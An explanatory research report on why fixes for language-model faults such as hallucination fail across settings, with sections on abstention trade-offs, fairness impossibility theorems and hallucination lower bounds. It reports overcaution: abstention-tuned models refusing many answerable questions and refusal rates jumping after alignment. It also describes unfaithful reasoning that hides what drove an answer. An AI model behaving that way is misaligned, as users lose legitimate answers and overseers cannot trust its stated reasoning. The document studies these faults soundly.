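# Why behaviour fixes for language models fail to transfer across settings

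## What a behaviour fix is and four reasons it can fail

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. It learns to do this from a very large body of text, but the training leaves it with faults. It states falsehoods fluently, strays from documents it should summarise, and gives explanations that do not match how it reached its answer. Developers mostly correct these faults one at a time. A correction often works in the setting where developers tuned it but does little on other tasks or makes some other behaviour worse. Researchers disagree about how much of this problem better engineering could solve.

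Trust-Align 3B is a typical case. It is a small open model tuned, using the method in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG* (2024), to answer only from documents that a search had supplied and otherwise to decline. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested it on 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. For 700 of them, the answer was in wiki pages that the search could reach. The other 300 asked about things added to the game later, such as copper horse armor, so the right response was to admit not knowing. The original model did so on 35.7% of those 300 questions and Trust-Align 3B on 89.3%. But Trust-Align 3B attempted only 43.6% of the 700 answerable questions, and its accuracy across all 700 was 22.7%, down from the original model's 49.1%.

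Trust-Align 3B withheld many answers that would have been good. The original model scored 43.2% on the 395 answerable questions that Trust-Align 3B declined. On the questions Trust-Align 3B attempted, it was about as accurate as the original (52.2% against 50.3%), so the tuning changed how often the model answered but hardly changed its accuracy.

Trust-Align trains a model to decline whenever the documents don't contain the answer, while the Minecraft test also accepts answers from memory, so the test is not entirely fair to the method. But this mismatch cannot fully explain the over-refusal. *GRAIT* (2025) describes the same problem as a general hazard of tuning models to say "I don't know", because they start saying it in response to questions they can answer.

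### Fixes, settings and side effects

A *behaviour fix* is a change to a model's training, weights, activations, decoding or prompt that is meant to correct one fault in its behaviour. A *setting* is the combination of task, prompts, data and measure in which someone tunes or tests the fix. A fix *transfers* if it keeps its effect in a setting it was not tuned in. A *side effect* is a change the fix causes in a behaviour it was not meant to change. *Abstention* means declining to answer, or saying "I don't know".

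The prompt counts as part of the setting because it can produce much of the behaviour credited to a fix. *Abstain-R1* (2026) presents a model whose abstention and answer accuracy rose together during training. Thakur and colleagues tested this model on the Minecraft questions, which came with search results of a kind it had never trained on. It abstained correctly 87.7% of the time but attempted only 73.1% of answerable questions, and it was less accurate than the model it started from. Much of the abstention came from Abstain-R1's prompt template, since the untuned model abstained correctly 75.7% of the time when given the same template.

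Side effects can be larger than the intended effect. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, gives refusal rates on a test of requests that look harmful but are meant to be harmless. The smaller model refused 3.6% of them after fine-tuning on example answers and 81.5% after the alignment stage that followed. Some of the prompts deserve a refusal, so the developers stand by the trend but not the absolute rates.

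Fixes come in several kinds:

- Fine-tuning continues the training on example answers, or on pairs of answers in which a rater has marked one as better. Reinforcement learning, a relative of it, lets the model produce its own answers and strengthens those that earn a high score.
- A weight edit directly alters some of the numbers that training has set, for instance to overwrite a single fact.
- A steering vector is a direction that a developer adds to the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) to push its behaviour one way.
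- A decoding rule changes how the program picks the next word from the model's probabilities.
- A prompt fix adds an instruction, such as "answer only if you are sure".
- Retrieval searches a collection of documents and puts the passages it finds into the prompt.

### Factuality and two kinds of faithfulness

Most of these fixes address a fault usually called *hallucination*, a loose term. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, apply it to content that is false, contradicts itself or lacks a reliable basis. Here it means a statement that a model presents as fact but that is either false or unsupported by the given source. These are different faults, and a fix for one can make the other worse.

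*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) distinguishes *source faithfulness*, agreement between a model's answer and the document it received, from *factuality*, agreement between its answer and the world. In the paper's example, a passage names the previous holder of an office, and a user asks who holds it today. A model that copies the name from the passage is faithful to the source but not factual. A model that gives the current holder's name is factual, although nothing in the passage supports its answer. If the user instead asks who held the office according to the document, the right answer is the name in the passage.

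Context-aware decoding, for example, runs the model with and without the passage and favours the words whose probability the passage raises. Huang points out that if the passage contains a wrong date, that date may be the word whose probability rises most. In that case, the rule makes the output more faithful to the passage but less accurate.

*Reasoning faithfulness* is agreement between the reasoning a model writes out and what actually determined its answer. For example, a multiple-choice question might include a note saying that the teacher thinks the answer is B. The model switches from C to B because of the note, then writes algebra that arrives at B without mentioning the note. This explanation is unfaithful even if B is correct, and fact-checking would not reveal that.

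### Calibration and discrimination

Many fixes rely on a confidence score, a number that estimates how likely an answer is to be right. A score can be good in two separate ways. It has good *calibration* if a share *p* of the answers given with confidence *p* is correct. It has good *discrimination* if it separates right answers from wrong ones.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) shows with a minimal example that a model can be perfectly calibrated and still have no discrimination. The model attaches confidence 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time, so its confidence matches its accuracy but doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A developer who wants to suppress the errors can set the threshold below 0.6, which lets every answer through, including the 40% that are wrong, or above 0.6, which suppresses every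 answer.

A model can also be poorly calibrated but still separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.9 to each right answer and 0.8 to each wrong one. Its calibration is poor, since the answers at 0.8 are never correct, but a threshold of 0.85 removes every wrong answer and keeps every right one. Abstention therefore depends on discrimination. A fix that improves only calibration brings the model's average confidence closer to its accuracy but doesn't improve the choice of which answers to withhold.

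### Moving along a trade-off curve or shifting it

Any model gives fewer wrong answers if it answers fewer questions, even if it declines at random, so a fall in wrong answers proves little by itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives far fewer wrong answers (0.05% of all questions against 8%), but the second gives far more right ones (72% against 4.95%). Neither comparison shows which model is better at deciding when to decline, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

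Their remedy is to track *coverage*, the share of questions a model answers, separately from *risk*, the error rate among those answers, and to compare models only at equal coverage. Raising the confidence threshold step by step produces a series of coverage and risk pairs. These pairs form a *trade-off curve*, which shows the best combinations of two goals that a system can reach. A fix can move a model along its curve or shift the curve itself.

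Take an invented model that faces 100 questions, and two invented fixes:

| | Answered | Right | Wrong | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no abstention | 100 | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| Original model, 40 least confident answers withheld | 60 | 51 | 9 | 15% |
| Fix A | 60 | 51 | 9 | 15% |
| Fix B | 60 | 57 | 3 | 5% |

A researcher could truthfully report that Fix A halves the error rate, but the original model does exactly as well with a threshold, so Fix A has only moved the model along the curve. Fix B has shifted the curve, because it reaches a point that the original model could not reach at any threshold.

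There are two ways to bring about such a shift, and Zhang and colleagues separate them with an identity. If *c* is coverage and *r₀* is the error rate before any abstention, then

$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here *G*ₐₙₛ is the net number of answers that the fix corrects, divided by the number of questions answered, and *G*_dis is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. In the table *r₀* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.6, so the leading term is 0.5. The plain threshold withholds 40 answers, 21 of them wrong, which reduces the risk to 15%. Fix B could reach 5% by withholding a better-chosen 40, 27 of them wrong. It could also reach 5% by withholding the same 40 as the plain threshold and correcting six of the remaining nine errors. Only the better choice of what to withhold is an improvement in abstention, since correcting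 errors makes the model itself more accurate.

Trust-Align 3B looks like Fix A. Thakur and colleagues plotted correct abstentions against attempted answers for 40 combinations of model and reasoning mode, and the three models tuned to abstain fell on or near the line formed by the other models. A line through different models is weaker evidence than a curve for one model, and nobody varied a threshold within Trust-Align 3B to produce such a curve.

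### Four explanations

A fix can fail in a new setting or damage another behaviour for at least four reasons. Each calls for a different response, and more than one can apply to the same failure.

**Incompatible criteria** are requirements that no system can meet together under stated conditions. For example, no model can answer every question without error if some have no available answer. Showing that criteria are incompatible takes a proof and a check that its conditions hold for the system in question. A single system that meets all the requirements under those conditions refutes the claim. There are two counterexamples to the loose idea that a model can invent fewer answers only by giving fewer right ones. *Compression-Aware Abstention* (2026) deleted parts of a model's stored record of its prompt and trained it to abstain when the deletion had removed the evidence for an answer. Confident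 wrong answers on those questions fell from 232 to 7, and the model did at least as well as before on questions it could still answer. In the Minecraft test, Gemma 4 31B abstained correctly on 83.3% of unanswerable questions and attempted 95.7% of answerable ones. It is about ten times the size of Trust-Align 3B, so its result doesn't show what a small model could manage.

**Missing information** causes a fix to fail when the model lacks something the task requires and changing its behaviour cannot supply it. If dissimilar methods fail at about the same level and adding the information reduces the failure, the two results together suggest this cause. In the Minecraft test, retrieval reduced the failure in this way. One round of search raised both the rate of correct abstention and the rate of attempted answers in 33 of the 40 combinations. On average, correct abstention rose from 17.1% to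 56.4% and attempted answers from 90.6% to 97.3%. More text does not always add information, however. When models could request further rounds of search, correct abstention fell back to 46.4% and accuracy barely changed.

A subtler version concerns information about the model's own errors. Yona and colleagues conjecture that models often have no internal signal that a particular answer is false. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) offers some support. It distinguishes hallucinations that draw on what a model has learned about a subject from those that do not. Tuning a model to refuse generalised well to hallucinations that do not draw on this knowledge, which have similar internal states. On those that do, the refusal rate reached only 33%. The researchers attribute this to internal states too varied for the model to learn one pattern of refusal from them.

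**A brittle method** is a fix that fails where another method could succeed. It often shows up under *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it meets later. We can identify a brittle method by finding a second method that works with the same information in the same setting. Zhang and colleagues provide such a comparison for R-Tuning, which trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions beyond its knowledge. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, R-Tuning had an average risk of 28.98%. The same starting models, with no such training and only a threshold on a good confidence score, had an average risk of 23.61% at equal coverage. Training for accuracy first and adding a threshold afterwards lowered it to 20.86%, so R-Tuning had not reached the limit of what these models could do.

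**A measure that rewards the wrong thing** can make a good fix look bad, or train a bad behaviour into the model. This can be detected by keeping the model and changing the scoring, or by keeping the task and changing the reward. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, note that OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher than GPT-5-mini on plain accuracy in a factual test called SimpleQA. But o4-mini answers nearly everything and gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstains more and makes far fewer errors. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is positive when *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). With *L* = 3, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely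 to be right. Plain accuracy sets *L* to zero, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

The same flaw can sit inside a training reward. *TruthRL* (2025) points out that a reward of +1 for right answers and −1 for everything else gives a model no reason to abstain rather than invent an answer, and adds a middle score of 0 for abstention. Too large a reward for abstaining can make a model abstain too often. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) gave a small model a reward of *b* for "I don't know" and *r* for a right answer on school mathematics problems. Before this training, the model was right on about 70% of the problems it answered. Their rule of thumb is that a model keeps answering when *p* times *r* exceeds *b*, where *p* is its chance of being right. When they set *r* low enough relative to *b*, the model ended up answering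 at most a fifth of new problems because of the rewards, not because of its mathematical ability.

### What proofs and experiments can settle

An impossibility theorem applies only to systems that satisfy its assumptions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that a model that closely matches its training text will make certain errors even if that text contains none. They also observe that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. The theorem does not cover this model because its output does not match the training text. The theorem is therefore consistent with the claim in OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* that hallucinations are not inevitable, since models can abstain.

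An experiment has the opposite weakness, because it can only show that the methods tried failed on the models and data tested, and a better method may be found later. The 33% refusal rate above comes from one way of tuning. Treating it as a limit on all methods would require further argument, which is why Yona and colleagues call their claim a conjecture.

Researchers in algorithmic fairness, who study whether automated decisions treat groups of people comparably, met both problems earlier. They proved that common fairness criteria conflict when groups differ in *base rate* (the share of a group that truly has the property being predicted), and some of their corrections for bias failed on new data. The comparison is useful because fairness criteria are precise enough that, in many cases, we can tell whether a failure was mathematically unavoidable or came from the method.

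## Proofs that common fairness criteria conflict, and their conditions

The conflict became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with what the defendants did over the next two years. Tolan (2018), in *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that among defendants who did not reoffend, 42% of black defendants and 22% of white defendants had a medium or high risk score. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants.

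Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning that black and white defendants with the same score went on to reoffend at practically the same rate. Both sides had their figures right, but ProPublica had instead compared the scores of people who had behaved alike. Researchers soon proved that no realistic score could have satisfied both sides.

### Three conditions that rarely hold together

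Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider any score that gives each person a probability of having some property, such as going on to reoffend. People who truly have the property are *positives* and the rest are *negatives*. With two groups of people, a fair score might have to meet three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, a share *v* of the people with score *v* are positives.
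- Balance for the negative class: negatives have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: positives have the same average score in both groups.

Northpointe's defence rests on the first condition and ProPublica's complaint on the other two. By the theorem, a score can meet all three only if the available information settles whether each person is a positive (perfect prediction) or both groups contain the same share of positives (equal base rates). Equal base rates guarantee only that some score meets the conditions, and that score may be useless. For example, giving everybody the base rate as their score meets all three but does not separate positives from negatives, like the model that attached confidence 0.6 to every answer.

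The proof is short. Take one group with base rate *p*, and let *x* be the average score of its negatives and *y* the average score of its positives. If 100 people have a score of 0.3, their scores add up to 30, and calibration means that 30 of them are positives. Adding up over all scores, the group's total score equals its number of positives, so its average score is *p*:

$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p, \qquad\text{or}\qquad x = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y)$$

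The two balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. But if *y* is below 1, the equation gives a different *x* for each base rate. If positives average 0.7 in both groups and the base rates are 50% and 30%, negatives average 0.30 in the first group and 0.13 in the second. When base rates differ, *x* can be the same in both groups only if *y* = 1. This makes *x* zero, so every positive scores 1 and every negative scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

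The argument applies however the scores are produced. Kleinberg and colleagues allow any rule that turns information about people into scores, including rules that use randomness and rules that can identify a person's group. The rule may even use the exact share of positives among people with the same recorded features. The theorem therefore covers a judge's estimates as well as a computer's. It also covers medical predictions, and researchers have measured the conflict between calibration and error rates in models that read X-rays. Better data or a better algorithm can reduce the conflict by bringing predictions closer to perfect, but cannot remove it while some uncertainty remains.

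Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version. If a score meets the three conditions to within a small tolerance, either prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. The departure from perfect prediction or equal base rates shrinks to zero with the tolerance, but it can be a good deal larger than the tolerance. For example, a 5% tolerance may allow base rates that differ by much more than 5%, and several replies to the theorem rely on this.

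### The size of the conflict

Courts often reduce a score to a label: high risk or not. For this case, Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives an identity that gives the size of the conflict as well as its existence:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

Here *p* is the base rate of reoffending. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders not labelled high risk. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk.

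The identity follows from counting. In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and *p*(1 − FNR)*N* of them are labelled high-risk. For each correct high-risk label, there are on average (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong high-risk labels by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

Take two invented groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 30%:

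| | Base rate | PPV | FNR | Correct labels | Wrong labels | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 50% | 80% | 20% | 400 | 100 | 20% |
| Group 2, same PPV and FNR | 30% | 80% | 20% | 240 | 60 | 8.6% |
| Group 2, PPV and FNR each 5 points lower | 30% | 75% | 15% | 255 | 85 | 12.1% |
| Group 2, same FNR and FPR | 30% | 63% | 20% | 240 | 140 | 20% |

If the high-risk label is correct equally often in both groups (equal PPV) and misses the same share of reoffenders (equal FNR), the false positive rates must be 20% in the first group and 8.6% in the second. Lowering PPV and FNR by five points each in the second group raises its false positive rate to about 12%. Raising it to 20% while keeping FNR at 20% requires lowering the second group's PPV to 63%, so more than a third of that group's high-risk labels would be wrong, compared with a fifth of the first group's.

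The same pattern appears in the COMPAS data. Chouldechova analysed 6,150 defendants and found that 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, equal PPV and equal FNR would make the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. ProPublica's figures, 42% and 22%, have a ratio of about 1.9. The base rates therefore account for most of the gap. The rest came from differences in PPV and FNR, which depend partly on where a court sets the threshold for high risk.

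Chouldechova describes two options. The first is to keep PPV at 59%, its value for white defendants, in both groups and lower the false positive rate for black defendants to that of white defendants. The label would then have to miss around 70% of black reoffenders. The second is to equalise both error rates and let PPV differ. By the identity, PPV would then have to be about 70% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Chouldechova thinks the second option may be better in at least some cases, and notes that setting a separate cutoff for each group can achieve it.

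The proofs don't determine which criterion to choose, because the criteria protect people from different harms. If a high-risk label adds a year to a sentence, the false positive rates of 42% and 22% mean that, among defendants who would not have reoffended, black defendants serve about ten weeks more on average than white defendants. If PPV is unequal, the same label implies a different chance of reoffending for each group, which gives a judge a reason to read it differently by race.

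Recorded base rates may also be wrong. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people recorded as non-reoffenders probably did reoffend. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in the other, the recorded base rates and error rates are both misleading. The identity still holds for any set of records, but it does not show whether the difference in base rates is real.

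### Replies that allow a tolerance

Few people who use such a system need its error rates to match exactly. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) examine how many more combinations of rates are possible if FPR, FNR and PPV may each differ slightly between groups. They divided each rate into steps of one percentage point and used a program to count the combinations that satisfy Chouldechova's identity. It found 3,640 combinations with no tolerance, all with equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. The totals depend on the step size, and each combination is only a set of rates that a model could have, so the comparison between the totals matters more than either number. With a tolerance of five points, they found many combinations as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

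A system can meet a tolerance set in percentage points by labelling hardly anyone high risk, because its false positive rates are then low in both groups. When PPV and FNR match across the groups, the ratio between those rates depends only on the base rates, and for base rates of 50% and 30% it is 2.3. With a PPV of 80% and an FNR of 80%, the false positive rates are 5% and 2.1%. These are within five points of each other, but one is still more than double the other, and the system misses four in five reoffenders.

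Bell and colleagues recognise the general problem, and they switched to ratios for their experiments on real data. Each rate in one group had to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times the same rate in the reference group. Their five datasets covered school exams in Ukraine, student grades in Portugal, loan defaults in Taiwan, diabetes in Bangladesh and an American census survey, and gave 32 pairings of an outcome with an attribute such as sex or race. For each pairing, they looked for a list of people to select, at most 70% of them true positives, that met all three tolerances without lowering PPV.

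Such a list existed at some length for 29 of the 32 pairings. It existed at every length for 15, and in all 15 the base rates were no more than 11.4 points apart. The German exam, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 8.6% for urban ones, was one of the three pairings with no such list at any length. In the diabetes data, where the base rates were 90% for women and 45% for men, such lists existed only at lengths covering 5 to 10% of the patients.

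These results are weaker than they look. The ratio rule is loose, since a PPV of 70% in the reference group allows anything from 56% to 84% in the other. More importantly, the program chose its lists by looking at the true outcomes. This proves that a fair selection exists, but a model that has to predict the outcomes may be unable to find it. Bell and colleagues leave open how to train a model that can.

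Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, come closer to an answer, because they tested their method on people whose outcomes it had not seen. They aim at three criteria:

- Demographic parity: both groups have the same distribution of scores.
- Equalised odds: positives have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and so do negatives.
- Predictive parity: people with the same score are equally likely to be positives, whichever group they belong to.

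The method sorts a trained model's scores into 50 bins. For each group, an optimiser then chooses the probabilities of moving people between bins, so that people move as little as possible while the largest gap in any bin stays below a limit for each criterion.

Hsu and colleagues tested this method on six prediction tasks from the American census survey, with limits meant to halve each gap. On new data, all three gaps shrank on every task but did not close. The score's ability to rank positives above negatives fell by less than 0.001, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The predictive parity gap shrank by 9% to 45%, and in the worst bin the groups' shares of positives still differed by 12 to 21 percentage points. The other two gaps were only a few points, partly because each of the 50 bins holds 2% of people on average, so even a three-point gap is larger than an average bin's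 whole share.

Hsu and colleagues accept the theorem but suggest that their criteria avoid its strict trade-offs by counting the people in each bin instead of adding up scores. That explanation seems wrong, because the exact versions of their criteria also conflict, and the method works only because it allows a tolerance. Equalised odds requires each bin to contain the same share of each group's positives and the same share of each group's negatives. If a bin holds both positives and negatives, the group with the higher base rate then has a larger proportion of positives in it, which violates predictive parity. Demographic parity also conflicts with calibration, because a calibrated score averages to each group's base rate *p*, so groups with different base rates cannot have the same distribution of scores.

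Both replies require only approximate equality, which is often more sensible than exact equality, and show that the remaining conflict can be small when base rates are close. Neither refutes the theorem, and the conflict stays large when base rates are as far apart as those for the German exam.

### A reply in which base rates can change

The proofs take base rates as given. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, point out that people may change their behaviour in response to the rule that judges them, as taxpayers do when they expect an audit. In their model, each person decides whether to comply with some requirement, at a private cost. A noisy rule then gives some people a favourable decision. A person complies if

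$$\text{cost} \le r \times (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$$

where *r* is the value of a favourable decision. TPR is the share of people who comply that receive one, and FPR is the share of people who do not comply that receive one anyway. If the rule favours 75% of the first and 50% of the second, and a favourable decision is worth $1,000, complying raises a person's expected gain by $250. Everyone whose cost is below $250 complies. The base rate is now a result of the rule.

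Penn and Patty use this to meet both sides' demands. They first add randomness to the decisions until both groups have the same error rates. Then they adjust *r*, which they call the stakes, separately for each group until the base rates match. With equal base rates and error rates, the groups also have equal PPV.

In one of Penn and Patty's examples, 50% of one group and 16% of the other would comply without any incentive, because costs are uniformly higher in the second group. Raising the stakes for the second group brings its compliance to 50% as well, but the same decision then has different consequences depending on a person's group, such as a larger fine or a larger benefit. They prove that when one group's costs are higher throughout, no rule with equal stakes and equal error rates can also equalise PPV.

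Other patterns of cost allow equal stakes. In a second example, strong incentives raise compliance from 50% in one group and 16% in the other to 84% in both. In a third, the only equal stakes that work punish compliance, which falls from 50% in one group and 84% in the other to 16% in both.

Penn and Patty say that they do not contradict the theorem. They use its second exception by making unequal base rates equal. This is possible only where people can still change the behaviour in question, so it could apply to tax compliance or eligibility for a benefit, but not to a medical diagnosis or a crime already committed.

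### Why these criteria fit general-purpose language models badly

All of these results concern a system that makes one kind of prediction about a known population, but a language model might screen job applications, edit an email and answer a medical question. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue that such a model cannot be fair in the technical sense, even on a single criterion. They find a different obstacle in each of the several fairness frameworks they examine.

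One old approach is to withhold the sensitive attribute, as when a lender removes gender from its data. This is not possible with text, because clues to such attributes are spread throughout it. In the paper's example, Alice grew up in Portugal and so found a trip to South America easy. Deleting "Portugal" removes the clue that she went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese. Language models can also infer a writer's age, location and gender from text that never states them.

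Criteria such as equal error rates are hard to apply for a different reason. They require a population with measurable base rates, but training text doesn't record outcomes for a defined set of people. Different tasks also call for different treatment of the same attribute. A lending decision should ignore gender, but a doctor may need to know a patient's sex, and an email about a dispute at work may make no sense if gender is removed. Removing this information to make a model fair at one task can therefore make it worse at another. Anthis and colleagues cite a proof by Lechner and colleagues (2021) that no nontrivial model can be fair on every data distribution it might be applied to.

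Two further arguments concern the systems around the model. Search engines can aim to give websites a fair share of visitors, but a chatbot that explains how to roast coffee beans may not send visitors to any of the sites it learned from. When one model's output feeds into another, as when a chatbot writes the instructions for an image generator, the combined system can be unfair even if each model is fair on its own.

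These are good reasons to distrust any general certificate of fairness for a language model, but they are not an impossibility result like that of Kleinberg and colleagues. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically and that the results of doing so would depend on particular assumptions. Several of the obstacles are also smaller when the task is specified. Suppose an employer has a language model sort 1,000 applications into "interview" and "reject", and has an agreed way of telling which applicants were suitable. Then *p*, PPV, FNR and FPR all have definite values, and Chouldechova's identity applies to the language model as it does to COMPAS. The tolerances of Bell and colleagues also apply. But editing an email involves no positive or negative class, so the criteria do not apply to it.

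The proof by Lechner and colleagues is similarly limited. Even if no model is fair on every distribution, a model may still be fair on the five or ten that its users care about, and testers can check those one at a time. Likewise, the point about combining models shows that someone has to test the combined system, not that it will fail.

The argument about gender in lending and in emails is closest to this report's subject because it involves a fix with a side effect. But the argument depends on the fix removing information about gender from the model entirely. A model could instead keep the information and use it only where the task calls for it. Anthis and colleagues consider this, judge it infeasible with current methods such as fine-tuning, and suggest that future models may be able to follow a general instruction to be fair in context. The argument therefore rests on the limits of current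 methods, and a better method could overturn it.

The paper overstates the theorems in one place, where it describes the common criteria as impossible to achieve together in practice "even to an approximation". The lists that Bell and colleagues found met three of these criteria to within 20% in most cases, although the lists were chosen in hindsight.

### What a theorem of this kind needs

The criteria have to be exact, because a small change in one of them can make the conflict disappear. Bell and colleagues replace PPV with overall accuracy in a version of the impossibility result. They write accuracy as (1 − FNR)*p* + (1 − FPR)(1 − *p*), where *p* is the base rate. If FNR and FPR are both 20%, accuracy is 80% whatever the base rate. Two groups with very different base rates can therefore have exactly the same error rates and accuracy, even when prediction is imperfect. Whether fairness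 is possible here depends on whether "equally reliable" means equal PPV or equal accuracy. Words such as "honest" or "faithful" are at least as ambiguous, so a proof about them also requires choosing a measure first.

The theorem also needs a condition under which the conflict arises, preferably one that people can check in advance. Fairness criteria conflict when base rates are unequal and prediction is imperfect. In the Ukrainian mathematics exam, the base rates for girls and boys differed by a third of a percentage point, so a developer would know before building anything that the conflict there is negligible. Without such a condition, it is hard to tell whether a particular failure is an instance of the theorem or a coincidence.

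Finally, a proof that fairness criteria conflict has to hold for every method, and results from one method are weak evidence that it does. Hsu and colleagues tested an earlier technique by Pleiss and colleagues (2017), which adds randomness to a model's scores to bring error rates closer together. On one task it reduced the gap in equalised odds from 0.033 to 0.023 but raised the gap in predictive parity from 0.15 to 0.41. Hsu and colleagues' own method, which they designed for these measures, reduced the first gap further, to 0.014, and left the second almost unchanged at 0.155. Most of the increase in the predictive parity gap therefore came from the earlier technique, not from a conflict between the criteria.

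## Proofs that some hallucination is unavoidable, and their conditions

Since 2024, theorists have published several proofs that language models must sometimes produce falsehoods. The proofs define hallucination differently and rest on different assumptions, so one proof can apply to a model even when another does not. Most concern factuality, and none deals with reasoning faithfulness.

### Facts that appear only once in the training text

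Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider statements that no general rule can confirm, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. They count any false statement of this kind as a hallucination. They make the model's task easier than in real life by assuming that every training document is true, that each contains at most one of these statements, and that the world does not change. Their result depends on two other assumptions, that false statements of this kind vastly outnumber true ones and that the training text gives no clue about which unseen statements are true.

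The result also depends on an unusual sense of calibration. So far, calibration has meant that a model's confidence in its answers matches its accuracy. Here it means that a model produces statements about as often as they occur in real text. More precisely, if all statements are grouped by how likely the model is to produce them, each group must make up the same share of the model's output as of real text. For example, if the model produces each of 1,000 statements with a probability of one in a million, together they should make up 0.1% of real statements.

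Suppose a million training documents each record one lunch, and 200,000 of these facts appear exactly once. If one document is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that no other document states its fact. A new document from the same source should resemble the removed one, so about 20% of new documents will state a fact the model has never seen. This way of estimating how much a sample has missed goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

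A calibrated model has to match that share, so about 20% of its own statements must be ones it has never seen. Putting seen and unseen statements in the same group hardly changes this, because the unseen ones are so numerous. The model cannot tell which unseen statements are true, and most are false, so nearly all of that 20% will be false. Kalai and Vempala prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

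$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; m - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,F}{H} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *m* is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of documents *n*. *F* and *H* are the numbers of possible true and false statements. If there are a million false statements for every true one, the last two terms subtract 0.03 and 0.7 percentage points in the example. The lower bound is then about 19.3%, minus any miscalibration.

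The bound holds for every training method. It can't be raised much in general, because Kalai and Vempala also construct a calibrated model whose hallucination rate is at most *m*. But a miscalibrated model can hallucinate less. A model that only repeats facts from its training text makes no errors, and in the example its miscalibration would be about 20 points or more, which cancels the bound.

The floor is also low for facts that appear many times. Kalai and Vempala expect book and article titles to be such facts, because authors, publishers and indexes all list them. They therefore suspect that invented references have another cause, such as a model's limited capacity. The theorem doesn't apply to arithmetic, because a model can learn the rules. It limits factuality but not faithfulness to a supplied document, because a program could in principle compare the output with the document and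 discard the mistakes.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied both the share of facts seen only once in training and the models' miscalibration. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of once-seen facts rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. The hallucination rate could stay below the share of once-seen facts because miscalibration rose too.

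They then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating some training examples. In the bigram models, counting about 6% of the statements one extra time halved hallucination in some cases. They also fine-tuned T5-Small, a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models), on invented biographies. When they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times in the last third of training, hallucination fell by roughly 40%. The model's accuracy on questions about particular facts stayed about the same, whereas with ordinary training it would have kept improving. These results fit the direction of the theorem but do not test the exact size of the effect it predicts. Miao and Kearns use the bound only as a guide, because the strength of both effects varied considerably between models.

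Keeping a model close to its training text makes it less useful for finding something new. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model hardly ever produces a true statement that was missing from that text. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, drop the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, since scientists usually have grounds for preferring some conjectures. They assume a "frontier" of conjectures, each with a probability between α and β of being true given the training data. Among the frontier statements that a model produces, the expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods then lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If the probabilities run from 20% to 50%, the model produces on average between one and four falsehoods for every discovery.

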